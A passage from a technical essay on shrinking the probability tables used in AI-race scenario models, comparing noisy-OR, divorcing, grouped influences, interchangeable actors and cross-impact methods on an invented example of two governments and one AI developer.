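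*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes a scheme of this kind. (EDT, evidential decision theory, judges a choice by how likely outcomes are given that choice.) The organiser cancels the market 99.9% of the time and can then act on its prices. The other 0.1% of the time, the organiser decides at random and the bets stand.

The drawback is that traders have little reason to do research for a bet that almost never counts. To give them the same expected reward as an ordinary $10,000 subsidy, the organiser has to offer $10 million when the bet does count. The post argues that an insurer could cover this for only slightly more than $10,000. Commenters objected that traders would still have money tied up in bets that almost never count, and that somebody could distort the prices with little risk of losing money.

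Random choice also helps when traders may lie to influence the decision. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two programmers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives programmer A a 60% chance and programmer B an 80% chance. An expert who thinks A's chance is 70% earns nothing by saying so, because the manager will hire B and cancel the bets on A. By pretending that B is incompetent, the expert can get A hired and collect a reward for the better forecast of A's chance.

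Chen and colleagues prove that a market can reliably reward honesty in such cases only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Payments then have to be larger for unlikely options. In *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021), a winning contract pays $1 divided by the probability of the chosen action, so it pays $20 if that action had a 5% chance. The organiser's maximum loss therefore grows without limit as the chance of choosing a bad option approaches zero.

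The organiser must also be willing to act against the advice it has paid for. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that the organiser can avoid this by asking a single expert to recommend an action, with suitable payments. But the organiser then gets a recommendation instead of an honest forecast for every row.

Probably the most serious difficulty for AI scenarios is that one actor cannot make another decide at random. A commenter on the 99.9% proposal raised this problem. They wanted to know what would happen if Apple sued them, but could not make Apple decide by lottery. Government A has the same problem with government B. A could in principle randomise its own decisions, but few governments would choose at random whether to require safety tests.

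### What a modeller can do

A modeller can add the common cause as a parent instead of using a market or a lottery. With the alarm included, each row shows what happens at a given level of danger, and the adjustment formula gives the effect of setting the choice. This doubles the number of rows, so the table for A, B and C would have 16.

It is hard to know which variables to adjust for. According to *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification*, adjusting for all the direct causes of the choice is enough. For a developer, those causes include what it knew and wanted when it decided, much of which an outsider can't see. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion (2026)* notes that this kind of adjustment fails when an unobserved common cause of the choice and the outcome remains.

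Adding more variables doesn't always improve the estimate. Suppose careful testing prevents accidents by finding flaws before release. Comparing cautious and fast developers only among cases with the same number of flaws found would then hide part of caution's effect on accidents.

The modeller can instead word the question as an intervention. Experts asked "How likely is an accident if C is cautious?" may or may not treat C's caution as a sign of danger, which is a problem for any survey that asks conditional questions about AI. It would be clearer to ask, "Suppose a court requires C to pass an outside safety test before each release, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous its systems are. How likely is an accident?" The modeller should also specify whether A and B know about the ruling, because their reactions are part of its effect.

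This wording adds no rows, but the experts have to mentally average over alarms. Their answers are also hard to check afterwards, because developers who turn cautious in reality will usually have had a reason. I would still choose this wording for a table meant to guide policy, and add the common cause as a parent where the experts can name one that matters.

A modeller who only wants to forecast can keep the observed probabilities and label the table as predictive. This takes no extra work, but readers will still be tempted to subtract one row from another. A table that showed only 13.4% for caution and 8.4% for speed would need a note explaining that developers are more often cautious after an alarm. Without it, a reader could conclude that caution adds five percentage points of risk.

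## Which simplifications shrink the table, and what accuracy do they cost?

Adding the alarm to the table for governments A and B and developer C doubled it to 16 rows, and a model with more actors would have hundreds before any simplification. A modeller who can't fill in that many rows has to assume that some of them are related, so that one number fills several rows or a formula calculates some rows from others. The reduction in numbers is easy to count, but the loss of accuracy depends on which rows the assumption gets wrong. In AI scenarios, these are often the rows where several actors race at once.

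The running example has only eight rows, all invented, so we can show this directly. When a method makes several rows share one number, the figures below use the middle value of those rows, as Drury and colleagues do in their review of such methods.

### Leaving an actor out

The simplest way to shrink the table is to drop a parent. Dropping one with two options halves the table, and dropping one with three cuts it to a third. If the modeller leaves out government B, each pair of rows that differ only in B's choice merges into one. For example, the risk when A is fast and C is cautious was 7% or 20%, depending on B, and is now 13.5% either way.

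That number still includes B's influence, averaged over what B might do. Taking the midpoint assumes that B is equally likely to go fast or not. In the earlier forecast where the governments tended to match, B went fast 83% of the time when A did, so a forecaster should enter 17.8% instead. Part of A's apparent effect on the risk may then be due to B.

Drury and colleagues recommend dropping only parents with notably little influence, and say that experts can compare parents' influence fairly easily. But a parent's influence can vary a lot between rows. A adds five points of risk by going fast when the other two actors are cautious, but 19 when both are fast.

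### Putting a variable in between

A modeller can also send some of the parents through an intermediate variable, which then replaces them in the outcome's table. The usual name for this is "divorcing". In the running example, the intermediate variable could be whether there is a race between the governments, defined as both of them going fast. The accident's table then has four rows:

| Race between the governments | Developer C | Accident |
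|---|---|---|
| no | cautious | 7% |
| no | fast | 16% |
| yes | cautious | 20% |
| yes | fast | 35% |

The two rows with a race are exactly right. The errors are in the safer rows, because the table no longer distinguishes one fast government from none. If all three actors are cautious, the table now gives a risk of 7% instead of 2%, which would badly mislead anyone trying to learn how safe a fully cautious world would be.

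With five actors and three options each, replacing two governments' choices with one yes/no variable cuts the accident's table from 243 rows to 54. If a fixed rule such as "both fast" determines the variable, it adds no probabilities. If the governments' choices only make the variable more or less likely, it needs its own table of nine numbers. The extra table can be worthwhile if the variable is something experts can picture, such as whether the two countries run joint inspections.

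*Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 2013) describes using this method in a network for diagnosing root damage in apple trees. The plant pathologist who supplied the judgements thought that waterlogged soil and cold winters had the same effect on three symptoms and on how easily a fungus could infect the tree. Henrion combined the two stresses into a single variable, set to the more severe of the two. This cut the tables of all four affected variables to a third of their size.

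In that case the two causes did the same thing. With governments, the more likely reason for grouping is that their choices interact. Drury and colleagues advise grouping the parents that interact most, because the outcome's table can't show how one member of the group interacts with a parent outside it.

### One summary for everything

If every parent feeds into a single yes/no summary, a yes/no outcome needs only two probabilities, however many actors there are. Drury and colleagues call this a simple canonical model. In the running example, the summary could be whether at least two actors go fast. The risk is then 18% if at least two do and 7% otherwise, so the figure for all three going fast drops from 35% to 18%.

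The modeller also has to choose the rule that defines the summary, which the count of two doesn't include. The rule divides the table's rows into two groups, and there are 127 ways to do this with eight rows and more than eight million with 24.

Some of the game models use such a summary. In Polborn's model, the risk of catastrophe depends only on the loosest player's choice. With five players and three levels of looseness, the table would need three numbers instead of 243. Such a rule is much easier to defend when it comes from a theory of the danger, as it does in Polborn's model, than when the modeller picks it to save work.

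### Separate causes and noisy-OR

A less drastic approach assumes independence of causal influences, meaning that each parent acts on the outcome through its own mechanism. The probability that a mechanism produces an effect depends only on its own parent, and a fixed rule combines the results. For a yes/no outcome, the number of probabilities is the sum of the parents' options rather than the product. Five actors with three options each need at most 15 probabilities instead of 243.

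The best-known version is noisy-OR. As Henrion explains, it rests on two conditions. Each cause has some probability of being enough to produce the outcome by itself, which can be called its strength, and this strength doesn't depend on which other causes are present. The outcome happens if at least one cause succeeds. A base rate covers all the causes that the model leaves out. An accident is therefore avoided only if the base rate and every fast actor fail to produce one:

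P(accident | choices) = 1 − (1 − base rate) × (1 − strength) for each fast actor, multiplied together.

With a base rate of 0.02 and strengths of 0.05 for each government and 0.10 for C, the risk when both governments are fast is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 11.6%. The other rows follow in the same way:

| Who is fast | Full table | Noisy-OR |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 2% | 2.0% |
| one government | 7% | 6.9% |
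| C | 12% | 11.8% |
| one government and C | 16% | 16.2% |
| both governments | 20% | 11.6% |
| all three | 35% | 20.4% |

With four numbers, noisy-OR reproduces six of the eight rows to within 0.2 points, but its estimates are far too low for the two rows in which the governments race. It assumes that causes act separately, so two causes together always add slightly less risk than the sum of their separate effects. In the full table, the governments together add much more than that sum, because a race is an interaction between them. Adjusting the strengths can't fix these two rows, which matter most, without making the rows with one fast actor less accurate.

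The error affects every use of the table. In the earlier forecasts, the overall risk was 18.8% if the governments chose independently and 20.6% if they tended to match. With noisy-OR it is 14.2% in both cases, so a forecaster would conclude that the governments' influence on each other hardly affects the risk. In the first section's game, noisy-OR would lead both governments to go fast, as they did without the interaction.

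Some of the game models also use noisy-OR. One uses it without a base rate, so two systems that each have a separate 20% chance of causing doom give a total of 36%. Gan's sum of hazards has the same form once each lab's speed is fixed. Neither calculation allows one developer's haste to make another's system more dangerous in itself.

### When separate causes are a reasonable assumption

Noisy-OR did well in Henrion's apple tree example. Late growth, which makes a tree vulnerable to cold, could result from late pruning, late fertilising or a warm autumn. An expert had estimated the probability of late growth for all eight combinations of these causes, including 10% with none of them, 60% with a warm autumn alone and 80% with late pruning alone. For a warm autumn and late pruning together, noisy-OR gives 91%, and the expert had said 90%. With noisy-OR, four estimates instead of eight would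 have been enough to fill in the whole table.

The 60% and 80% already include the base rate, so Henrion corrects for it before combining them. In the running example, if an expert puts the risk at 7% when only A is fast, the implied strength is (0.07 − 0.02) / 0.98, or about 5.1%, which the calculation above rounds to 5%.

Henrion also extended the formula to causes with several levels. For one symptom, five numbers replaced a table of 18. The results were mostly close to the expert's own, although the largest difference was 15 points. For an outcome with several levels of severity, the extended formula takes the worst level that any single cause produces. In Henrion's network, that reduced a table of 54 numbers to ten. The table from the second section with five actors, three options and four outcomes would shrink from 729 numbers to 33, with six for each actor and three for the base rate.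 But under this formula, if each developer's haste could cause only a minor accident, their combined haste could never cause a serious one.

*An Empirical Study of the Use of the Noisy-Or Model* (2010) compared a hand-built network with a noisy-OR version of it on real data and found that the noisy-OR version performed no worse. *A Score-and-Search Approach to Learning Bayesian Networks with Noisy-OR Relations* (2020) describes a program that searches data for noisy-OR relations. It handled 13 of 16 standard datasets and found such relations in nine of them. But Woudenberg and van der Gaag (2015) show in *Propagation effects of model-calculated probability values in Bayesian networks* that careless use of noisy-OR can produce poorly calibrated probabilities, which don't match how often things happen. They also identify conditions under which noisy-OR does little harm even when its assumptions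 are false.

These findings are only mildly reassuring for AI scenarios. A network can perform well overall and still be badly wrong about a rare combination of causes, because few cases depend on that combination. A reader of an AI table may care most about one such combination.

Much of the problem in the running example comes from the OR, not from the separate mechanisms. Suppose the governments interact because a faulty system causes an accident only if it gets past both governments' regulators. Each regulator misses it with a probability of 14.1% if its government is cautious and 49.5% if its government is fast. Multiplying the two regulators' probabilities gives a risk of 2% with no fast government, 7% with one and 24.5% with two. If C's speed still adds a separate 10% chance of an accident, the risk with all three fast is 32%.

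The two regulators act independently, as the causes do in noisy-OR, but an accident now requires both to fail. This version needs five numbers and comes much closer to the 20% and 35% in the full table. A modeller should therefore ask the experts how the causes combine before giving up on separate causes.

### Grouping the actors that interact

Experts may not be able to explain how the causes combine. Drury and colleagues argue that assuming a separate mechanism for every parent is usually too strong anyway. In 2025 they proposed a weaker assumption, called surjective independence of causal influences, which lets a group of parents share a mechanism. Parents within a group can interact in any way, but the groups act separately.

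In the running example, the two governments, A and B, share a mechanism, and C has its own. The governments' mechanism needs three strengths: 5% if only A is fast, 5% if only B is, and 18.4% if both are. Adding the base rate and C's strength makes five numbers. The row with both governments fast is now exactly 20%. With all three actors fast, the risk is 1 − 0.98 × 0.816 × 0.90 = 28%, still seven points too low. The shortfall comes from the interaction among all three, which a model can't represent if it keeps C separate from the governments.

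An expert might find it hard to say how likely "the governments' mechanism" is to cause an accident. Drury and colleagues acknowledge that these mechanisms often don't correspond to anything in the real world, which makes questions about them ambiguous. A modeller can avoid the problem by asking for the risk when both governments are fast and C is cautious, then calculating the mechanism's strength from the answer. An answer of 20% gives a strength of (0.20 − 0.02) / 0.98 = 18.4%.

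Drury and colleagues describe three variants, in which chance enters between the choices and the mechanisms (as in the calculation above), between the mechanisms and the outcome, or at both stages. They generally recommend starting with fixed rules inside each group, because experts can settle these in ordinary conversation. In one of their examples, either heavy rain or strong wind may be enough to reduce foraging by honey bees. The governments' group could have the fixed rule that only a race between them matters. Combined with noisy-OR between the groups, this rule would require only three numbers, but the risk with one fast government and a cautious C would fall from 7% to 2%.

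The methods compare as follows on the running example:

| Method | Numbers | Both governments fast | All three fast | Average error over the eight rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 8 | 20% | 35% | none |
| Leave out B | 4 | 13.5% | 25.5% | 5.1 points |
| Intermediate "race" variable | 4 | 20% | 35% | 1.1 points |
| One summary (at least two fast) | 2 | 18% | 18% | 4.1 points |
| Noisy-OR | 4 | 11.6% | 20.4% | 3.0 points |
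| Both regulators must fail | 5 | 24.5% | 32% | 1.0 points |
| Governments share a mechanism | 5 | 20% | 28% | 1.0 points |

A simplified table can have a low average error and still lead to the wrong decision. C earlier judged the drawbacks of caution to be as bad as 12 points of accident risk, so caution is worthwhile only during a race, when it lowers the risk by 15 points. If the governments are assumed to share a mechanism, caution lowers the risk by only eight points during a race, so under that simplification C should never be cautious. Using the "race" variable gives a slightly larger average error but keeps the 15-point reduction, so C should still be cautious during a race.

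### A test on a medical table

Drury and colleagues tested the methods on the 24-row anxiety table from the second section. Its parents are depression, high blood pressure, sex and how long a person sleeps. For each method, they looked for the simplified table closest to the original, then added up the differences between the two tables' probabilities of anxiety over all 24 rows. Dividing their totals by 24 gives the average error per row, and their row-by-row results show the largest error:

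| Method | Numbers | Summed error | Average error per row | Largest error in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a parent | 12 | 0.6487 | 2.7 points | 10.5 points |
| Divorcing | 8 | 0.5072 | 2.1 points | 10.7 points |
| Single summary | 2 | 1.2693 | 5.3 points | 25.0 points |
| Independent influences | 9 | 0.5520 | 2.3 points | 13.8 points |
| Grouped influences | 14 | 0.3700 | 1.5 points | 7.0 points |

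Filling every row with the same figure of 9.3% would give an average error of 9.2 points. All five methods have much smaller average errors, but some single rows are still far off. For women with high blood pressure and no depression who sleep more than nine hours, the original probability of anxiety is 30%, and the independent-influences version gives 16%.

According to the paper's text, independent influences scored better than divorcing, but its figures show the opposite. Divorcing has the lower score, which is better, and also needs fewer numbers. The gap is small and depends on two rows for men with high blood pressure who sleep more than nine hours. The original table has a probability of exactly 50% in both rows. They may lack data, because the method that produced the table starts from equal odds, so a row with no patients would come out at 50%. Without these two rows, the summed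 errors are almost the same, at 0.507 for divorcing and 0.511 for independent influences.

These are best-case results. Drury and colleagues used the full table to find the best numbers for each method, but a modeller would need these methods when no such table exists. Experts' errors would then add to the methods' errors, although shorter questionnaires might make the experts' errors smaller. The computer also chose the groups and rules. For independent influences, it could search 32,767 ways of combining four mechanisms, so the score is weak evidence of how accurate plain noisy-OR is. The best grouped version kept blood pressure separate, gave the other three parents a shared mechanism, and needed 14 of the original 24 numbers.

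The test also covers only one table, which involves no strategic behavior. A person's blood pressure doesn't change because someone else sleeps less. The methods could easily rank differently on a table in which actors respond to each other, so the test is better evidence that single rows can be badly wrong than that any one method is best.

### Interchangeable actors

Other simplifications make use of features that are common when the parents are actors. If several actors are interchangeable, the risk depends only on how many of them choose each option. With n actors and m options, the number of rows is the number of ways to divide n actors among m options:

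rows = (n + m − 1)! / (n! × (m − 1)!)

The exclamation mark means the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to that number, so 4! is 24. For five actors with three options each, the formula gives 21 rows instead of 243. For ten actors with two options each, it gives 11 rows instead of 1,024, because the number of fast actors can be anything from zero to ten.

Counting interchangeable actors preserves interactions between them, which is a major advantage over noisy-OR. Experts can assign whatever risk they think is right to the row for five fast developers, regardless of the row for one. In the running example, governments A and B have identical effects, so a table based on how many of them are fast and on C's choice needs only six numbers to reproduce all eight rows exactly.

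Treating the three actors as interchangeable reduces the table to four rows, for no, one, two or three fast actors. The average error is only 1.1 points, but the estimated risk when only C is fast falls from 12% to 7%. This error isn't surprising, because developers and governments do different things. The same problem could arise with two governments if one oversees most of the leading developers and the other few.

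The assumption is probably most reasonable for developers of similar size under the same laws. Even then, it applies only to the outcome in question. Two developers may add equal accident risk and still differ in how likely they are to go fast, or in what they gain from it. A forecaster needs to know those differences to calculate the probability of each count.

### Choices that matter only in some rows

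Sometimes one actor's choice makes the others' choices irrelevant. Suppose one of government A's three options is to enforce a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful systems. If the halt works, the accident risk may not depend on whether the other four actors wanted to go fast. In a table of 243 rows, the 81 rows with the halt in place can then be merged into one, which leaves 163.

*Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks* (Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues, 2013) formally defines an outcome as independent of a parent in a particular context if changing that parent never changes the outcome's probabilities while certain other variables are held at fixed values. Its opening example has three yes/no parents and eight rows. When the first parent is "yes", the other two don't matter, so the table needs at most five different sets of probabilities.

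They store such a table as a tree. The tree first splits on whether A enforces a halt. If A does, that branch ends with one set of probabilities; otherwise, the tree splits again on what the next actor does. They argue that trees make it particularly easy to get probabilities from experts, because each branch reads like a rule. They also report that two commercial programs already had special features for entering such tables.

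The order of the questions matters. Starting the tree with developer C would mean repeating the question about the halt on every branch, which could hide how little C matters once a halt is in place. Researchers have since used other forms to save space. *A New Perspective on Learning Context-Specific Independence* (2020) describes diagrams that merge identical branch endings, and tables made up of rules.

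Context-specific independence preserves the interactions in the remaining rows. The main danger is assuming that a choice is irrelevant when it is only less important. For example, a halt might not cover systems that developers have already released, and then how carefully they tested those systems would still matter.

### Payoffs that depend on a few neighbours

A game model also needs payoffs. The graphical games of Kearns and colleagues can shrink the payoff tables, because each actor's payoffs depend only on its own choice and its neighbours' choices.

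Suppose two countries each have a government and two developers, and each of the six actors can be cautious or fast. Their choices can combine in 64 ways, so the full game has 6 × 64 = 384 payoffs. Now suppose a developer's payoff depends only on its own choice, its domestic competitor's and its government's, and a government's payoff depends only on its own choice, the other government's and those of its own two developers. Each developer then needs eight payoffs and each government needs 16, which reduces the total to 64.

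An accident that affects everyone makes each actor a neighbour of all the others, but a modeller can still keep most of the saving by splitting each payoff into two parts. The first part covers profits and influence and depends only on the actor's original neighbours. The second is the actor's loss from an accident multiplied by the accident's probability. All six actors take that probability from one shared table of 64 rows. The model then needs 64 numbers for the first part, 64 for the accident probabilities and 6 for the actors' losses, or 134 in total.

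A drawback of this split is that a shared accident creates loops in the diagram of neighbours, so a modeller couldn't use the efficient method that Kearns and colleagues developed for finding equilibria and would have to find them in some other way. Their method is for diagrams that branch like a tree and have no loops. It starts at the ends of the branches and works inwards. For each pair of strategies by an actor and the next one inwards, it records whether everybody further out could be playing a best reply. This avoids checking every combination of choices for the whole group.

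### Choosing a method and checking it

For an ordinary Bayesian network, Drury and colleagues suggest first dropping parents with little influence and then considering the forms of grouping. They would try independent influences before the more complicated grouped version, and they stress that the best choice can differ between variables.

It makes more sense to start by checking whether some actors are interchangeable and whether some choices matter only in some rows. Where these assumptions are true, they reduce the number of probabilities the table needs without removing any interactions. The modeller can then group the remaining actors who make each other's choices more dangerous, either behind an intermediate variable or in a shared mechanism. It is reasonable to treat the resulting groups as separate causes if the experts can't describe an interaction between them. Dropping an actor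 or using a single summary should come last.

The methods can be combined. For example, a scenario might have two interchangeable governments and three interchangeable developers, each with three options. Counting alone reduces the table from 243 rows to 60, since there are six possible counts for the governments and ten for the developers. If the two groups also act separately, 15 numbers are enough: one base rate, five strengths for the governments and nine for the developers. An expert could estimate that many with some care. If that is still too many, the modeller can have experts judge some rows and interpolate the others.

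Some of the saved time should go into checking, because each assumption makes a claim about rows that nobody has filled in. The modeller can ask experts about one or two of those rows directly and compare their answers with what the assumption implies:

| Assumption | Question that tests it |
|---|---|
| An actor has little influence | Does its choice still matter little when all the others are fast? |
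| An intermediate variable or summary is enough | Do two combinations with the same value of that variable carry the same risk? |
| Causes are separate | Does the risk with several fast actors match the formula? |
| Groups are separate | Does the risk match when members of different groups are fast together? |
| Actors are interchangeable | Does the risk stay the same if two actors swap choices? |
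| A choice doesn't matter in a given context | Does the risk stay the same there, even at that choice's most extreme option? |
| Payoffs depend only on neighbours | Does a distant actor's choice leave the payoff unchanged? |

In the running example, one extra question would have exposed noisy-OR's error. An expert who had given the base rate and the three single-actor risks would put the risk at 20% when both governments are fast, while the formula gives 11.6%. Asking about the row where all three actors are fast would also show that the grouped version is seven points too low.

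Small mismatches between the formula and the experts' answers are inevitable, and those answers are too rough for a difference of one or two percentage points to mean much. A mismatch is serious if it would change which row the actors are likely to reach or what one of them should do. In that case, the modeller can enter a separate number for the mismatched row and keep the formula for the rest.

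## How do scenario methods get from thousands of combinations to a few?

Noisy-OR and similar shortcuts fill in every row of a table from a few numbers, whereas scenario planners usually leave most rows out and describe the rest in detail. Ten factors with five possible outcomes each would give almost 9.8 million rows. *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment* (Salo, Tosoni and colleagues, 2021) reports that company and public-policy studies typically keep between four and eight.

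### Grids with two or three questions

The simplest way to get a short list is to ask very few questions. Two either/or questions give four scenarios, and three give eight. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026; reposted by the site Kritik Bakış), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, uses three. Its questions are whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence (AI that far outpaces humans) or level off for a long period, whether rivals will find breakthroughs easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing to build the most advanced systems or concentrating on using and imitating existing ones.

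Sullivan and Feldman call the eight combinations "worlds" and discuss US policy in each. If superintelligence is achievable, copying is hard and China is racing, they expect the US government to tighten export controls as far as it can enforce them. If progress levels off, copying is easy and China is racing, they think the same controls would help less and might backfire.

The grid thus treats China's choice as a condition and US policy as the decision, which suits an American reader. It gives no probabilities, although the essay recommends that intelligence agencies track the odds of each world. The three questions also affect one another. China's decision to race depends partly on how Beijing judges the answers to the other two, and Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost at once if the United States reaches superintelligence. They also consider a mutual restraint agreement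 in the first world, where China is racing at full speed, but if the agreement worked, the two countries would no longer be in that world.

US policy can move the country between worlds too, since, as the essay acknowledges, export controls can make catching up harder. Testing a policy inside each world misses this effect. Suppose the United States values the outcomes as follows (invented numbers):

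| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| No export controls | 10 | 4 |
| Export controls | 9 | 3 |

Controls score one point lower in both worlds, so a planner who compares policies one world at a time would reject them. But if controls raise the probability that catching up is hard from 40% to 70%, their expected value is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.2, compared with 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4 without them. A planner therefore needs to consider how a policy changes the probability of each world as well as how it performs there.

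Axes can also be used to map scenarios instead of generating them. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, places five AI scenarios by the speed of progress and by how concentrated development is. It says that the dimensions are not precisely defined and that the positions are approximate. The map shows readers how the scenarios differ, but it is too imprecise to check whether the five cover all the possibilities.

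### Striking out impossible pairs

Morphological analysis starts with many more factors and removes combinations that contradict themselves. The analyst lists the factors and their possible states, then checks whether each pair of states from different factors could coexist. The analyst keeps a combination only if every pair of states in it could coexist.

Ten factors with three states each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. But they form only 45 pairs, each with 3 × 3 = 9 cells, so the experts can judge all 405 cells in a long but feasible questionnaire.

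In the running example, suppose developer C is based in government A's country, and A, when cautious, requires outside safety tests. C then can't release untested systems, so the analyst strikes out the pair "A cautious, C fast". This removes two of the eight rows, one for each choice by government B.

A judgement about one pair rules out more combinations in a larger model. With ten three-state factors, each struck cell rules out 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations, though other struck cells may already have ruled out some of them. The number that remain also depends heavily on how strict the experts are. If each cell has an independent 10% chance of being struck, about 515 combinations remain on average. If the chance is 20%, only two or three do.

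Experts therefore need to distinguish "impossible" from "unlikely". Someone might strike out "A fast, C cautious" because a developer seldom holds back when its government moves fast. In the earlier forecast with independent choices, that pair had a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. Striking it out would also remove the row where both governments go fast and C stays cautious, which has a 20% accident risk.

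### From a card game to cross-impact analysis

Cross-impact analysis estimates how one event changes the probability of another, instead of judging whether the two can coexist. *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* (Roponen and Salo, 2023) traces the method to a game that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed in the 1960s for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company. Each card in the game described a possible event and its probability. Players rolled a die to find out whether the event happened, and if it did, turned the card over to see how the probabilities of other events changed.

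Gordon and Hayward's 1968 paper on the method also used events that either happen or don't. Many later versions are in effect the card game on a computer:

1. Give every event a starting probability, and list how each event would change the others' probabilities if it happened.
2. Pick an event and use a random draw to settle whether it happens.
3. If it happens, adjust the probabilities of the events still to come.
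4. Continue until every event has an outcome, and record the combination.
5. Repeat many times. The share of runs that end in a combination is its estimated probability.

The starting probabilities and the adjustments can easily contradict each other. Suppose each government has a 60% chance of going fast, and A going fast raises B's chance to 83%. In the card game, B's chance stays at 60% if A is cautious. Over many runs in which A moves first, B goes fast 0.6 × 83% + 0.4 × 60% = 74% of the time, although the experts said 60%. If B moves first and the adjustment works the same way in reverse, A goes fast 74% of the time instead. To keep B at 60% overall, its chance has to fall to 25% when A is cautious, as it did in the earlier forecast with matching governments.

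Simulation also gives imprecise estimates of the probabilities of rare combinations. A combination with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear about 10 times in 100,000 runs, but could easily appear 7 or 13 times by chance. Roponen and Salo point out that such combinations can have serious consequences.

### Cross-impact balances

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle's cross-impact balance method, published in 2006, doesn't use probabilities. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* explains that analysts fill a matrix with scores from −3 to 3 for how strongly each state of one factor inhibits or promotes each state of the others. They then look for stable, or consistent, combinations. To test a combination, they add up the scores that each possible state of a factor receives from the other factors' states in that combination. The combination is consistent if every factor is in the state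 with the highest total, with ties allowed.

Here is an invented matrix for the two governments and the developer. Each actor has only two options, so one number per cell is enough. A positive number means a push towards going fast, and a negative number of the same size means an equally strong push towards caution.

| Influence from | On A | On B | On C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cautious | – | −1 | −2 |
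| A fast | – | +2 | +1 |
| B cautious | −1 | – | 0 |
| B fast | +2 | – | +1 |
| C cautious | −1 | 0 | – |
| C fast | +1 | +1 | – |

Take the row where both governments are fast and C is cautious. A's total is 2 − 1 = +1 and B's is 2 + 0 = +2, so both should be fast, as they are. C's total is 1 + 1 = +2, so C should be fast too, but it is cautious, and the combination fails. The same check for all eight rows gives:

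| A | B | C | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Who would switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cautious | cautious | cautious | −2 | −1 | −2 | nobody |
| fast | cautious | cautious | −2 | +2 | +1 | all three |
| cautious | fast | cautious | +1 | −1 | −1 | A and B |
| cautious | cautious | fast | 0 | 0 | −2 | C |
| fast | fast | cautious | +1 | +2 | +2 | C |
| fast | cautious | fast | 0 | +3 | +1 | B |
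| cautious | fast | fast | +3 | 0 | −1 | A and C |
| fast | fast | fast | +3 | +3 | +2 | nobody |

Two scenarios survive: everyone holds back, with an accident risk of 2%, or everyone races, with a risk of 35%.

This check has the same form as a search for an equilibrium, with the totals in place of payoffs, so the scores need as much justification as payoffs do. Reversing only the four scores between the governments, so that a cautious government pushes the other towards speed (+2) and a fast one pushes it towards caution (−2), replaces both surviving scenarios. The new ones are A and C fast with B cautious, which has an accident risk of 16%, and B fast with A and C cautious, which has a risk of 7%.

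Salo and colleagues object that the consistency rule is too restrictive for risk assessment. In one of Weimer-Jehle's examples, with five factors, only three of 324 scenarios are consistent. Salo and colleagues also construct matrices with no consistent scenarios, including one with three factors and 27 scenarios. They attribute such failures to inconsistency in the experts' statements. When the factors are actors, however, reasonable statements can also lead to this result, because the actors' responses can form a cycle. If A copies B while B does the opposite of A, one of them always wants to switch, so no combination is stable.

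A more serious problem is that stable scenarios can leave out much of the probability. In the earlier forecast with matching governments, the two rows that survived the first matrix have a combined probability of only 44%. Those rows contribute 12.4% to the accident risk, compared with 20.6% for all eight. The comparison is rough because the forecast assumed that C chose independently and the matrix didn't. Still, Salo and colleagues are right that someone assessing the safety of a nuclear waste repository, for example, can't ignore the scenarios that nobody wrote up. They accept that careful analysts can pick dangerous scenarios and allow for the others, but argue that the method offers no formal way to tell whether the allowance is large enough.

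### Bounds on the risk

Salo and colleagues instead keep every combination and treat its probability as an unknown. They ask experts how many times more likely one outcome becomes once they learn that another occurs. The answer is a multiplier:

multiplier = P(a | b) / P(a).

If B's chance of going fast is 60% in general and 83% when A goes fast, the multiplier is about 1.39. The same multiplier applies to A's chance of going fast when B does, so experts have only half as many questions to answer. Because it is symmetric, the multiplier measures only how much knowing one actor's choice changes the probability of the other's, whereas the scores in cross-impact balances describe the effect of one on the other.

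Each statement from the experts limits the possible probabilities. Before accepting a new one, a computer can calculate the lowest and highest values that fit the earlier statements. For example, if each government has a 60% chance of going fast, the chance that both do must be between 20% and 60%, and the multiplier must be between 0.56 and 1.67. An expert who says that A going fast makes B "twice as likely" to go fast has contradicted one of the 60% figures, and can correct the mistake immediately.

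Once all the statements are in, an optimisation program finds the lowest and highest overall risk that they allow. For the running example, with the chance of going fast at 60% for each government and 70% for C, the results are:

| What the experts have stated | Lowest overall risk | Highest overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each actor's own chance of going fast | 15.9% | 22.8% |
| Also: both governments go fast with probability 50% | 19.8% | 21.5% |
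| Also: C's choice is independent of A's, and of B's | 20.4% | 21.1% |

A cautious regulator can use the figure on the right, and everyone can see how much each extra judgement narrowed the range. But somebody still has to supply the accident risk in every row. Salo and colleagues suggest that models or formulas can sometimes provide these values, or that experts can judge them from two or three factors at a time. The optimisation also becomes harder when the multipliers are fixed but the individual probabilities are not, because the constraints then contain products of unknowns.

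Some users need a single probability for each scenario instead of a range. Roponen and Salo calculate these probabilities by solving a series of optimisation problems, even when some of the experts' judgements conflict. They developed the method for cases such as 11 factors with three outcomes each, which give 177,147 scenarios, and applied it to the effects of 3D printing on the Finnish Defence Forces. The probabilities can then be used in a Bayesian network to answer what-if questions.

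Probabilities for the less likely scenarios deserve less trust. *Refining a probabilistic cross-impact methodology for scenario analysis*, a set of slides on a student thesis, compares two definitions of a cross-impact. The most probable scenarios had similar probabilities under both definitions, but the probabilities of the other scenarios differed significantly.

### What pairs leave open

The last line of the table of bounds still has a range because judgements about pairs don't settle what three actors do together. A starker example shows why. Suppose A and B each have an even chance of going fast and choose independently, and C goes fast exactly when the two governments differ. Four combinations are possible, each with a probability of 25%:

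| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| cautious | cautious | cautious |
| fast | cautious | fast |
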